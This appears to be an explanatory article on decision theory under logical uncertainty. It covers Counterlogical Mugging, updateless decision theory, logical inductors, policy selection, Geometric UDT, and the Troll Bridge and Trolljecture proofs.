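An agent that had no idea about the digit would set p to one half and pay, expecting 50 cents. The universal inductor's p is close to 1 or close to 0. If the digit is 1, the agent is nearly certain that it will never have to pay, so the policy of paying is worth about $2 and the agent adopts it. If the digit is 0, the same policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses. It collects $2 when the digit is 1 and keeps its dollar when the digit is 0, which is better than always paying or always refusing.

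This result looks doubtful because if the digit were different, the agent's calculation would come out differently too. When the predictor imagines that the digit is 0, it should imagine an agent that believes the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. The agent's bluff works only if it would still believe the digit was 1, notice that something was wrong, and pay because it believed it was inside the predictor's supposition.

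A universal inductor may well behave like this, because its probabilities come from a market that includes every efficient trader. Some calculate pi by well-known methods, some use methods no mathematician has discovered yet, and some estimate it by random sampling. Others work on encrypted data, so an outsider can't tell what they are calculating, or check themselves repeatedly and report an error if anyone changes a bit. Traders can even store digits of pi in the price of an obscure statement for other traders to read. To make the whole market accept the false digit, a predictor has to change all of these calculations, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

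At that point it isn't clear that any agent is left to ask about. For example, a decision procedure might choose its policy using a standard matrix operation, such as the singular-value decomposition. We can't sensibly ask what the procedure would do if matrices had no such decomposition, because the procedure wouldn't work without it.

A reader objected that this analysis changes the problem. Counterlogical Mugging is supposed to concern questions that the agent can't answer in advance, and a logical inductor can't predict a digit that is too distant for any efficient program to calculate. The objection holds for agents that must decide within a fixed time. The analysis uses the probabilities that the inductor approaches as it runs forever, which do cover the distant digits. A real agent could still be in a similar position with any digit it has time to calculate, including the 10,000th.

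### Is the problem fair?

A predictor that can't change every calculation could change only the ones it recognizes. Imagine two inductors that face the bet above when the digit is 1, and that are both nearly certain it is 1. In the first, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor doesn't recognize. After surgery, this inductor still believes that the digit is 1 and pays, so the predictor rewards it. In the second, most of the money belongs to traders whose methods the predictor recognizes. After surgery, this inductor believes that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay, so it gets nothing.

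The two inductors have the same beliefs about the digit and would act alike in every situation that could really arise. One gets the money because its calculations are harder to recognize. The writer who established the name Counterlogical Mugging calls the problem unfair because the predictor rewards an agent's "ritual of cognition" instead of what it does. By Yudkowsky and Soares's test, a fair problem may reward agents only for what they do or would do. A defender of the problem could reply that the inductors differ in what they would do if the digit were 0, but this assumes that there is a fact about what they would do then, which Dai denies.

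An agent that knew the digit and could foresee the surgery would do best to rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs showed signs of the predictor's tampering. This works only if the predictor simulates the rewritten agent. If the predictor instead supposes that the digit was 0 from the beginning, it will imagine an agent that learned this before the game and rewrote itself to refuse, and the real agent will get nothing.

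In a discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski tries to specify what would make such a predictor unfair. He thinks an agent should be able to handle a predictor that copies it and shows the copy evidence the agent might expect to see. But if the predictor gives the copy an entirely different prior, the agent can't be expected to control what the copy does. An agent that expected this might want to rewrite itself, but it would also rewrite itself if someone threatened everything it valued, and giving in to that threat wouldn't prove that its decision theory was bad.

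Demski then saw a possible way to do well even here. When the digit favours the agent, the altered copy decides whether the agent gets the money. The agent can in turn help a copy that believes the opposite about the digit when the digit is against the agent. Each could reason that the other will decide as it does, and so cooperate, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. The agent would still refuse to pay a predictor if it had considered the favourable case extremely unlikely from the start.

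### Versions without surgery

Other formulations avoid altering the agent. One uses a limit on computing time. At an early time, everybody has 10⁵ steps of computation, which is too few to learn anything about whether the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is odd. Later, everybody has 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which is enough to find out. At the early time, the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. It can do this in the ordinary way, by conditioning, because it doesn't yet know the digit and gives "odd" a probability of about one half. Once the digit is known, the two outcomes are:

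- If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10 with probability p.
- If it is odd, the agent may pay $1.

Before the calculation, a reliable payer expects about 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, and a reliable refuser expects $0. The predictor never has to suppose something it knows to be false, and there is no altered copy for an agent to detect. This answers the complaint that the problem makes no sense, at least for predictors that commit before they know the digit. It doesn't answer the complaint for Nesov's version, because his predictor has already worked out the digit.

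A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tried to write down a complete version using proofs. The coin is a mathematical statement that only a long proof can settle. If it is true, an agent that pays loses $100. If it is false, the agent gets $10,000, provided the predictor finds a proof of medium length that "if the coin is true, the agent pays". The agent searches only short proofs. For each act, it looks for a proof of what the act earns if the coin is true and if the coin is false, adds the two amounts, and takes the act with the higher total.

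1. Medium-length proofs are enough to simulate the agent in full, and a short proof shows this. The agent can therefore prove that paying earns −$100 if the coin is true and $10,000 if it is false, for a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could beat this only if the predictor rewarded the agent anyway, for a total of $10,000. The predictor would then have a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the coin is true.
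3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses.
4. Together, these two proofs would show at medium length that the coin is false. Only a long proof can settle the coin, so this can't happen, and the agent pays.

The commenter found a flaw in this apparent success. We know that the coin is hard to settle, but the agent can't rule out a medium-length proof that the coin is false. If there were such a proof, "if the coin is true, the agent pays" would be provable for every agent, and the predictor would reward refusers too. To rule this out, the agent would have to use short proofs to show that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which is impossible. The agent therefore pays only because it fails to work out what would happen if it refused.

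Demski suggested that an agent with a logical inductor might do better, because it could learn from experience, or from standard assumptions in cryptography, that certain statements are hard to settle. It would then treat the coin's outcome as probably hard to settle, without having proved that it is. The commenter agreed that this might work.

### What the four theories answer

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they know the digit is 8, for the same reasons as with the physical coin. As before, a CDT agent might pay if it thought it could be the predictor's simulation. Dai described how surgery could create this kind of doubt. When the agent's pi subroutine returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit is even or the predictor has altered the subroutine, so it should act as if it doesn't know. An agent with several independent ways to calculate the digit would have less reason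 for this doubt.

FDT as it stands gives no definite answer to Counterlogical Mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that their agents would need to suppose only a narrow range of impossible things, mainly to work out how a forecast would change if the FDT algorithm returned a different output. Here the agent also has to suppose that pi has a different digit, and someone has to supply a graph showing what else would change as a result. If the graph treats the digit like a coin with equal chances, FDT pays. If the agent's probabilities obey the usual rules, the true digit has probability 1 from the start, so a different digit gets no weight and FDT refuses.

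UDT pays if its prior gives the odd digit enough probability and the predictor's method rewards agents that pay. With Nesov's stakes, the break-even probability is only 1 in 101. If the prior included every mathematical truth, it would give the odd digit zero probability, and UDT would refuse to pay.

The choice of prior matters more when the possible gain and loss are close in size. The first digit of 2 to the power 65,536, written in decimal, is 2. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 because this digit is even, and would have paid $9 if it had been odd. An agent that gives odd and even equal probability values paying at −$0.50 and refuses. But the first digits of very large numbers are usually small. This pattern, known as Benford's law, gives an odd first digit a probability of about 61%. An agent that uses it values paying at about $1.57 and pays. An agent that has done the full calculation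 values paying at −$10. All three agents know how the number is defined and differ only in how much mathematics they have used.

The agent must also consider how the predictor picked its question. If the predictor searches for complicated false statements and offers a reward if they are true, it will take money from anyone who is unsure about them, and UDT should refuse. Nesov excludes this by stipulating that the predictor's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. The agent also can't assume that the predictor would offer the same bet if the digit were odd, since its code might then do something else. The agent has to imagine a world with an odd digit, and within that world imagine the predictor supposing that the digit is even. Paying makes sense only if the situation the predictor supposes there is the one the agent is actually in.

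Dai's original definition also doesn't settle what UDT should do after the agent has calculated the digit itself. The predictor's announcement that the digit is 8 is an observation, so it doesn't change the prior that the agent uses. A calculation inside the agent's own program could count as another such observation, as Nesov thinks it should, or as part of working out which policy is best.

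## Should an agent ignore what it has computed?

Counterlogical Mugging raises the question of whether an updateless agent should treat its calculations as it treats its observations, and act as if it had never computed the digit of pi.

### The successor argument

One argument for ignoring a computed result involves an agent that has to write its own successor. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit and a "smart" one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. If each decides for itself, the stupid agent should agree to pay and the smart one should refuse. But suppose the stupid agent writes the smart one's program. With Nesov's stakes, it values a successor that pays at $4,950 and one that refuses at nothing, so it writes one that pays and would want to replace one that refuses.

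The successor shouldn't ignore its calculations altogether. If someone offers it an ordinary bet on the digit, it should compute the digit and bet on the winning side, and its predecessor would want it to. It needs an inherited "logical prior" only when a predictor's payments depend on what it would have done. Even this is demanding, because the successor has to keep paying when the answer looks as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

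Dai had earlier posed a bargaining problem with the same structure. One agent wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants as many staples as possible, and a digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of what it wants, or hand control to the loser, which can make 10²⁰ of what it wants. Before either can compute the digit, each thinks it has a one-half chance of winning. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 10¹⁰ of what it wants if the winner will keep control and 0.5 × 10²⁰ if the winner will hand it over, so both would sign a contract requiring the winner to hand over control. But once the paperclip maximizer has computed the digit and knows it has won, handing over control brings it no paperclips.

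One reader first answered that the winner should keep everything, since both agents know the digit and the loser has nothing left to offer. Someone then asked which decision theory would reject the contract while the digit was still unknown. The reader conceded that there was no easy answer, because computing the digit seems to make both agents worse off, whatever the digit is. Even the winner gets only 10¹⁰ paperclips, while the contract was worth 5 × 10¹⁹.

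### No prior to return to

With a physical coin, a UDT agent uses the prior it had before the toss, but a logical inductor has no equivalent prior. Its early prices can be almost anything, and its later reasoning changes them in ways that couldn't be predicted from them. The second half of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how an agent that relies on such prices can lose money.

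The agent again chooses between $5 and $10 every day. Each day there is also a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus, provided the predictor forecast that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. Suppose the bonus is $1,000 and the predictor is always right. The policies then earn:

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
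|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $1,005 | $505 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $1,010 | $507.50 |
| Take the $10 on 0 and the $5 on 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

Garrabrant gives the predictor enough computing power to foresee the agent's random trials, so exploration doesn't mislead the agent as it did in the earlier variant. An agent that didn't know the bit would find that trying the $5 brought an extra $1,000 half the time, and would learn to take the $5.

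Because the agent knows the bit, it learns separately about days when the bit is 0 and days when it is 1. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so taking the $10 is better. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0. Nothing it does now affects that, so taking the $10 is better again. The agent therefore ends up always taking the $10, although before learning the bit it would have wanted to commit to the third policy.

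*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a further obstacle to giving such an agent a prior. UDT chooses a response to every possible observation, but an agent also changes its beliefs just by thinking. In that case, the closest thing to an observation is the agent's complete list of beliefs at the time. For a logical inductor, these beliefs are the prices in its market. A sentence that states all of them is much longer than any sentence the market has priced so far, so the inductor has no probability for it.

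Sam Eisenstat has proposed pricing these long sentences by a separate rule, under which today's price for any statement must equal its expected price tomorrow. Each change in price then counts as a Bayesian update on the new prices. Demski and colleagues consider the rule incomplete, because an inductor can satisfy it by assigning probability 1 to its prices never changing.

### Deciding early and computing later

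A simpler compromise is policy selection. The agent spends a short, fixed time choosing a policy, and only then computes as much as that policy requires. Since the policy can be a program, it can include both "pay the mugger" and "if someone offers an ordinary bet, compute the digit first".

The MIRI workshop ended with a design of this kind, which the notes call UDT 1.5. The agent starts with a weighted set of theories, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", even though one of these must be inconsistent. For each program it could run next, it randomly samples proofs in these theories that show how much running the program would earn, with each proof's probability depending on its length. It then runs the program with the highest average earnings. With suitable weights, which somebody has to supply, this agent pays in the mugging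 and computes the digit for an ordinary bet.

Policy selection also leaves open how long the agent should think before it chooses. If it thinks for too long, it learns the digit and refuses to pay, but if it stops too soon, it chooses a policy for the rest of its existence using beliefs that may be nonsense. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski points out that the agent could choose the policy of thinking more before committing. But it would have to recognize how poor its early beliefs are, and logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about beliefs at that stage.

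Demski's example in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* is a mugging that turns on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. There are many quick tests that rule out some numbers, and it isn't clear how many the agent should use before choosing its policy. Suppose the number is close to 10¹⁰⁰. The predictor asks for $100 if it isn't prime, and gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid if it is. Paying is then the better policy when the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1 in 101:

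| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | About 1 in 230 | Refuse |
| Also that it is odd | About 1 in 115 | Refuse |
| Also that 3 doesn't divide it | About 1 in 77 | Pay |
| That it has a factor | 0 | Refuse |

As in the Benford's law example, more arithmetic can reverse the recommendation, and no row is an obviously natural place to stop.

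The stopping point matters less in what Demski calls all-upside cases. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. If it then treats the contents of the box as settled, it takes both boxes, and the predictor will have foreseen this. An agent that decides to one-box before working out the forecast finds a full box in the actual world, so it doesn't need a precise prior to see that deciding early is better. The mugging is a mixed-upside case, because the benefit goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in. Whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the probabilities the agent started with.

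### What the predictor keeps fixed

Another way to decide how much to compute is to ask what the predictor keeps fixed when it works out what the agent would have done. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) describes a mugging with two bits. The first (auxiliary) bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it with 75% probability. If the second bit is 0, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, the predictor gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid if the bit had been 0. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit before it chooses a policy.

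An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. An agent that looks first, and pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1, expects

0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625.

Looking first helps because it lets the agent refuse when the odds are bad. But this works only if the predictor leaves the auxiliary bit as it really was when it imagines the second bit being 0. A predictor might instead reason that if the second bit had been 0, the auxiliary bit would probably have been 0 too, and ask what the agent would have done in that case. The expected payoffs are then different:

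| Policy | Predictor keeps the real auxiliary bit | Predictor sets the auxiliary bit to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

With the second kind of predictor, an agent that looks first and then follows the odds will lose money, so it should choose its policy before looking.

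"Doubts about Updatelessness" generalizes the first case using the standard proof that free information never lowers expected utility. The proof applies to whole policies as well as single acts, as long as the predictor keeps the information fixed in every case it considers. An agent should therefore learn everything the predictor will keep fixed, and be updateless only about the rest. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

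Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a biased coin. The coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a UDT agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. On heads, the predictor asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent uses them as evidence and pays when the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, that probability is 11/12, so the agent refuses. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the evidence and always pays.

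This approach would have the agent in the digit-of-pi case use every calculation that the predictor leaves alone. It doesn't specify which calculations these are, and Dai thought that this part of Nesov's problem had no objective answer.

### Racing to decide first

An agent that commits early can gain at the expense of agents that decide later. In the game of Chicken, a driver who has visibly committed to going straight forces a sensible opponent to swerve. In "Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection", Demski says that when both drivers are UDT agents, the result is "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to settle its policy first, so that the other has to react, but each also wants to understand how the other will respond, which takes time.

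Ordinary agents can often predict each other because they have seen how similar games turned out. An updateless agent ignores that experience. This is reasonable when it is coordinating with its own later selves, which share its prior. But two separate agents may have different priors and choose policies that clash disastrously, without either being able to foresee the clash from its prior.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on UDT under logical uncertainty, doubts that a better prior could remove this danger. In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto argues that any prior must end somewhere, well before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently. An agent could try to choose which information is safe to use, but Soto thinks the same problem applies to that choice. If the agent uses everything it knows to choose, it gives up the advantage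 of committing early, and if it ignores some of what it knows, it is being updateless again and may choose badly.

One reader of Soto's objections suggested updating on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay when a physical coin lands tails and refuse when the coin is a digit it has computed. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and if it expected many logical muggings, it could build another agent to deal with them. Soto replied that the two kinds of information can't be sharply distinguished. An agent that reads a digit of pi off a calculator has arguably both observed it and computed it. Other agents might also keep exploiting those that update on logic.

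Demski's view in 2019 was close to the reader's. Being updateless about empirical facts still seemed worthwhile to Demski, but being updateless about logic didn't seem to make sense. Demski was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

### The same mugging every week

Demski returned to the subject in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a mugging that repeats every week forever. Each week, the predictor asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week that it predicted the agent would pay. UDT always pays, because the choice between always paying and never paying has the same structure as a single mugging with larger amounts. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and even more so if the mugging depended on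 a digit of pi instead of a coin toss.

UDT can also fail to learn from experience in less contrived ways. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it lives in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy would ignore UDT's advice on Earth. This possibility stops a UDT agent from paying muggers, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth, just as the rival predictor that rewards refusers does. A sensible agent wouldn't give Lizard World a 50% chance, but it needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds that might interfere in this way. Standard discussions avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agent's prior matches the problem statement exactly.

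Open-minded updatelessness, which Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author introduced in 2023, lets an agent's prior change without the agent updating fully on everything it sees. Demski considers requiring an agent to follow UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, where that earlier time keeps moving forward. With a lag of one year, the agent would pay the weekly mugger for a year and then stop, though it could still pay when a new coin came up. Demski offers this requirement to show what UDT lacks and does not claim that every rational agent must meet it.

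The obvious objection is that the agent would foresee this change and want to rewrite itself to prevent it, because in the first week it still thinks that paying for ever is the best policy. Demski replies that this assumes the agent should trust its original prior. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use the same prior as humans, but have only narrowed this down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which was right and switch to it, instead of always acting on an even mixture of the two. People are in much the same position, because they are still working out which prior they would endorse.

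Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the post, agreed that an agent can't both learn and keep following its prior forever. Kosoy thinks agents should follow their priors about physics but learn about logic.

### Would a UDT agent leave itself alone?

The successor argument assumes that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. When Demski wrote the defence of open-minded UDT, nobody seemed to have proved this, even for agents without logical uncertainty.

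Löb's theorem had blocked earlier attempts for agents that reason by proof. Such an agent wants its successor to act on whatever the successor proves, but if both use PA, it can't prove in advance that everything the successor proves is true. Demski and Garrabrant report that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so for no reason can put off a task forever, always confident that they will do it later.

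Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues, for instance, proved that a logical inductor learns to make today's estimate of a quantity match what it expects to estimate on a given later day. In this sense, it can trust its later beliefs before it knows what they will be.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use probabilities to prove three results about UDT. The first concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once:

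1. Take any policy in which the agent rewrites some of its later responses.
2. There is another policy in which it only pretends to do the rewriting, and then gives the new responses anyway. From outside, the two look identical.
3. Assume that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. The two policies then have the same expected utility.
4. So no policy that involves rewriting is strictly better than the best policy without it.

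Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to do new thinking at each decision and can't predict all its choices in advance.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses one act at a time. The second result shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, but the result assumes that the agent's separate choices never combine badly, as they did when two copies of the agent both chose A. The third result relies more on the agent's own reasoning. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 but not which acts this will lead to. But the proof also assumes that each rewriting act can change only one response, that the world treats a forced response exactly like one the agent would have chosen, and that the agent expects its choices to fit together.

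The most demanding assumption is that the agent values its later choice as highly as the best option it will have, even though it doesn't yet know which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit that an agent with limited computing power couldn't be expected to know this. In a later paper, which the *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes as an incremental improvement, Demski allows every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

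These theorems support the successor argument for an agent with a coherent prior and very accurate self-knowledge, but they don't cover a logical inductor in its first days. Demski expects an agent with a crude prior to rewrite itself if it can see how crude the prior is, and the new version might well update on what it computes.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

If an agent can't trust the probabilities in its prior, it could treat the prior's possibilities as parties to a negotiation. "In Defense of Open-Minded UDT" gives an example in which an agent has $500 and the predictor will ask it for $100 up to five times on a single coin toss. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes its final wealth if the coin lands heads multiplied by its final wealth if it lands tails. This is the mathematician John Nash's rule for fair bargains, assuming that each party would get nothing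 if they failed to agree.

| Payments | Wealth if the coin favours the agent | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Ordinary UDT would maximize the average and pay all five times.

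Demski turned this idea into a decision rule in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The prior is divided into hypotheses, and the fallback is whatever policy an agent that updated normally would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses i, of

EUᵢ(π) − EUᵢ(fallback),

where EUᵢ is the expected utility if hypothesis i is true. The aim is for every hypothesis to do at least as well as it would if the agent had simply updated.

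Demski's main example is an AI that has to learn what people value. It starts out assigning equal probability to rainbows and puppies, and it will soon find out which is right. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis assigns value only to the universe in which it is true, a UDT agent learns what people value and provides it, for an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95.

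Now suppose the utility function under each hypothesis gives equal weight to what would happen in the universe where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while giving people what they want is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even when it has learned that people want puppies. Geometric UDT doesn't, because always making rainbows scores 0 under the puppy hypothesis, whereas the fallback of giving people what they want scores 90. No policy can improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the agent can do no better than the fallback.

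The writer cousin_it objected that the agent should make rainbows. If it really makes no difference under either hypothesis which universe the agent affects, the agent has no reason to find out which one it is in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that always making rainbows would be a catastrophe if people in fact value puppies, and that a guarantee of serving their true values matters more than the best average result across the values they might have had. Their disagreement is much like the one over whether to pay the mugger.

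The rule also has technical problems. If two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that one gains only when the other loses, the product stays at zero even when a different policy would benefit all the others. One reader noticed that if a policy makes two hypotheses worse off, their two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the rule has to exclude such policies explicitly.

Geometric UDT's recommendation in Counterlogical Mugging depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate hypotheses, paying can only lose money under the even one, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both, Geometric UDT reduces to ordinary UDT, and the agent pays if its prior gives the odd digit enough weight. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski suggests dividing the prior according to what the agent is unsure whether to care about. An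 agent that wants money only in the real world could then refuse to pay without being irrational. Demski still favours UDT over theories that always update, but accepts that its need for a prior is a real disadvantage, which CDT and EDT avoid. Demski also leaves open which mathematical truths that prior should include.

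## Why does a logical agent refuse to cross in Troll Bridge?

In Troll Bridge, the agent's payoff depends on whether PA is consistent. An agent that reasons in PA can't settle this by computing for longer, as it usually could with an unknown digit of pi, because PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Mathematicians are about as sure that PA is consistent as they are of anything, so the agent could safely cross the bridge. But it refuses, because it proves that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

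Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) is the standard account of the problem. It credits the mathematical results to Sam Eisenstat, whose original example had no troll, and says the story probably came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

### The troll and the agent

An agent can reach the place it wants to go by crossing a bridge or, less conveniently, by wading through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, this means that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

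| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| The agent stays off the bridge | 0 | 0 |

The agent is proof-based, and we assume that it can tell whether PA proves a given statement. The universe U and the agent A are these two programs:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA proves a contradiction, return -10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

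A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10", cross
    if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 10", stay
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0", cross
    if PA proves "if A() = stay then U() = 0", stay
    otherwise, stay
```

This agent looks for the best outcome first. That protects it from spurious proofs, much as the chicken rule does, so it would correctly take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

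### The proof

Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its program, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
4. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing: −10, and either 10 or 0. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't cross.
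5. PA then also proves that crossing yields 10, because anything follows from a false condition. PA can verify that it has proved this, and that the first line of the agent's program then makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
6. Since PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U is −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, U is −10, which is L. They relied on the supposition that PA proves L, so PA has established "if L is provable, then L is true".
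8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

The agent now has a proof that crossing would lead to an explosion. As long as PA is consistent, the agent has no proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. It can easily prove that staying yields 0, so it stays.

Demski supposes that the agent crosses before supposing that L is provable, and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment that this isn't valid in general. The theorem requires PA to prove "if L is provable, then L is true" outright, and here PA would have proved it only on the assumption that the agent crosses. Reversing the two suppositions, as above, repairs the proof.

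Armstrong also worried that the argument depends too much on the agent's program, particularly its default action when it finds no useful proof. In the program above, the default never matters because PA always proves that staying yields 0. For programs where it does matter, Demski suggests changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. An agent that behaved sensibly only with the right default would be worrying anyway, since nobody knows how to choose that default in advance.

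### Reasoning backwards

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. One would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. It also reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by stepping onto a bridge. Demski doesn't object to the refusal itself in this version, because a proof-based agent acts on what it can prove, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe when that depends on the consistency of PA.

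L is true, but only because the agent never crosses. Likewise, the conclusion of the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem is true only because the agent never takes the $10. In that problem, PA can prove that the agent won't take the $10, but in Troll Bridge it can't prove that the agent won't cross, because it can't prove its own consistency. PA does prove that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent.

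Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the problem to the kind of inference made in step 3. There, the inference in PA goes from the agent crossing to the agent's search for a proof having succeeded. This is "causally backwards", because the search causes the act. The inference is logically valid, and someone who saw the agent crossing could use it to work out what must have happened, but it isn't what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed.

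A CDT agent blocks such inferences by removing the arrows into its act. If we could do the same here, we could suppose that the agent crosses without inferring anything about its search or concluding that PA is inconsistent. Eisenstat argues that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

### The conjecture that short proofs show real consequences

Eisenstat devised the original example to refute a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. Researchers had been looking for a way to tell which consequences of a false supposition are real. Garrabrant conjectured that if "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q", then Q is what would really happen if P were true. Nobody could prove the conjecture because nobody had defined what would "really" happen, but one clear counterexample would refute it. The people who first discussed the conjecture at a workshop had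 trouble finding one, and they nicknamed the conjecture the "Trolljecture".

In Eisenstat's example, act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 always yields 5. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes act 2. It ends up with 5. PA nevertheless proves that act 1 yields 0:

1. Let S be the supposition that the agent takes act 1 and gets something other than 0.
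2. Given S, PA must be consistent, since otherwise act 1 would yield 0.
3. Also given S, the agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves that act 1 yields 10. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it proves that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10. In other words, PA proves S.
4. A consistent theory that proves S doesn't also refute it, so PA with S added as an axiom is consistent.
5. PA with S added has therefore proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this, so PA refutes S.
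6. So if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite statement, that if the agent takes act 1, it gets something other than 0. This is because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would find the proof it was looking for, take act 1 and get 0. According to the conjecture, the agent would therefore have got 0 by taking act 1, and PA would have been inconsistent. Most people would say the agent would have got 10. Eisenstat notes that even someone who is unsure about such a strange supposition should be surprised that a theory of counterfactuals gives 0 with certainty.

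Eisenstat also gives a version in which both proofs exist, because a defender might object that this example compares a proof with no proof at all. The agent now considers only proofs of length up to n. One PA proof that act 1 yields 10 traces the agent's program to show that it takes act 2, then uses the fact that a false condition implies anything. This proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken act 1. The proof of the wrong answer, that act 1 yields 0, is much shorter, since its length grows only logarithmically with n.

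*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the idea by adding the consistency of PA as an explicit premise. It scores a statement Q by comparing the shortest proofs of Q and of its negation from a given set of premises:

score of Q = length for not-Q / (length for Q + length for not-Q).

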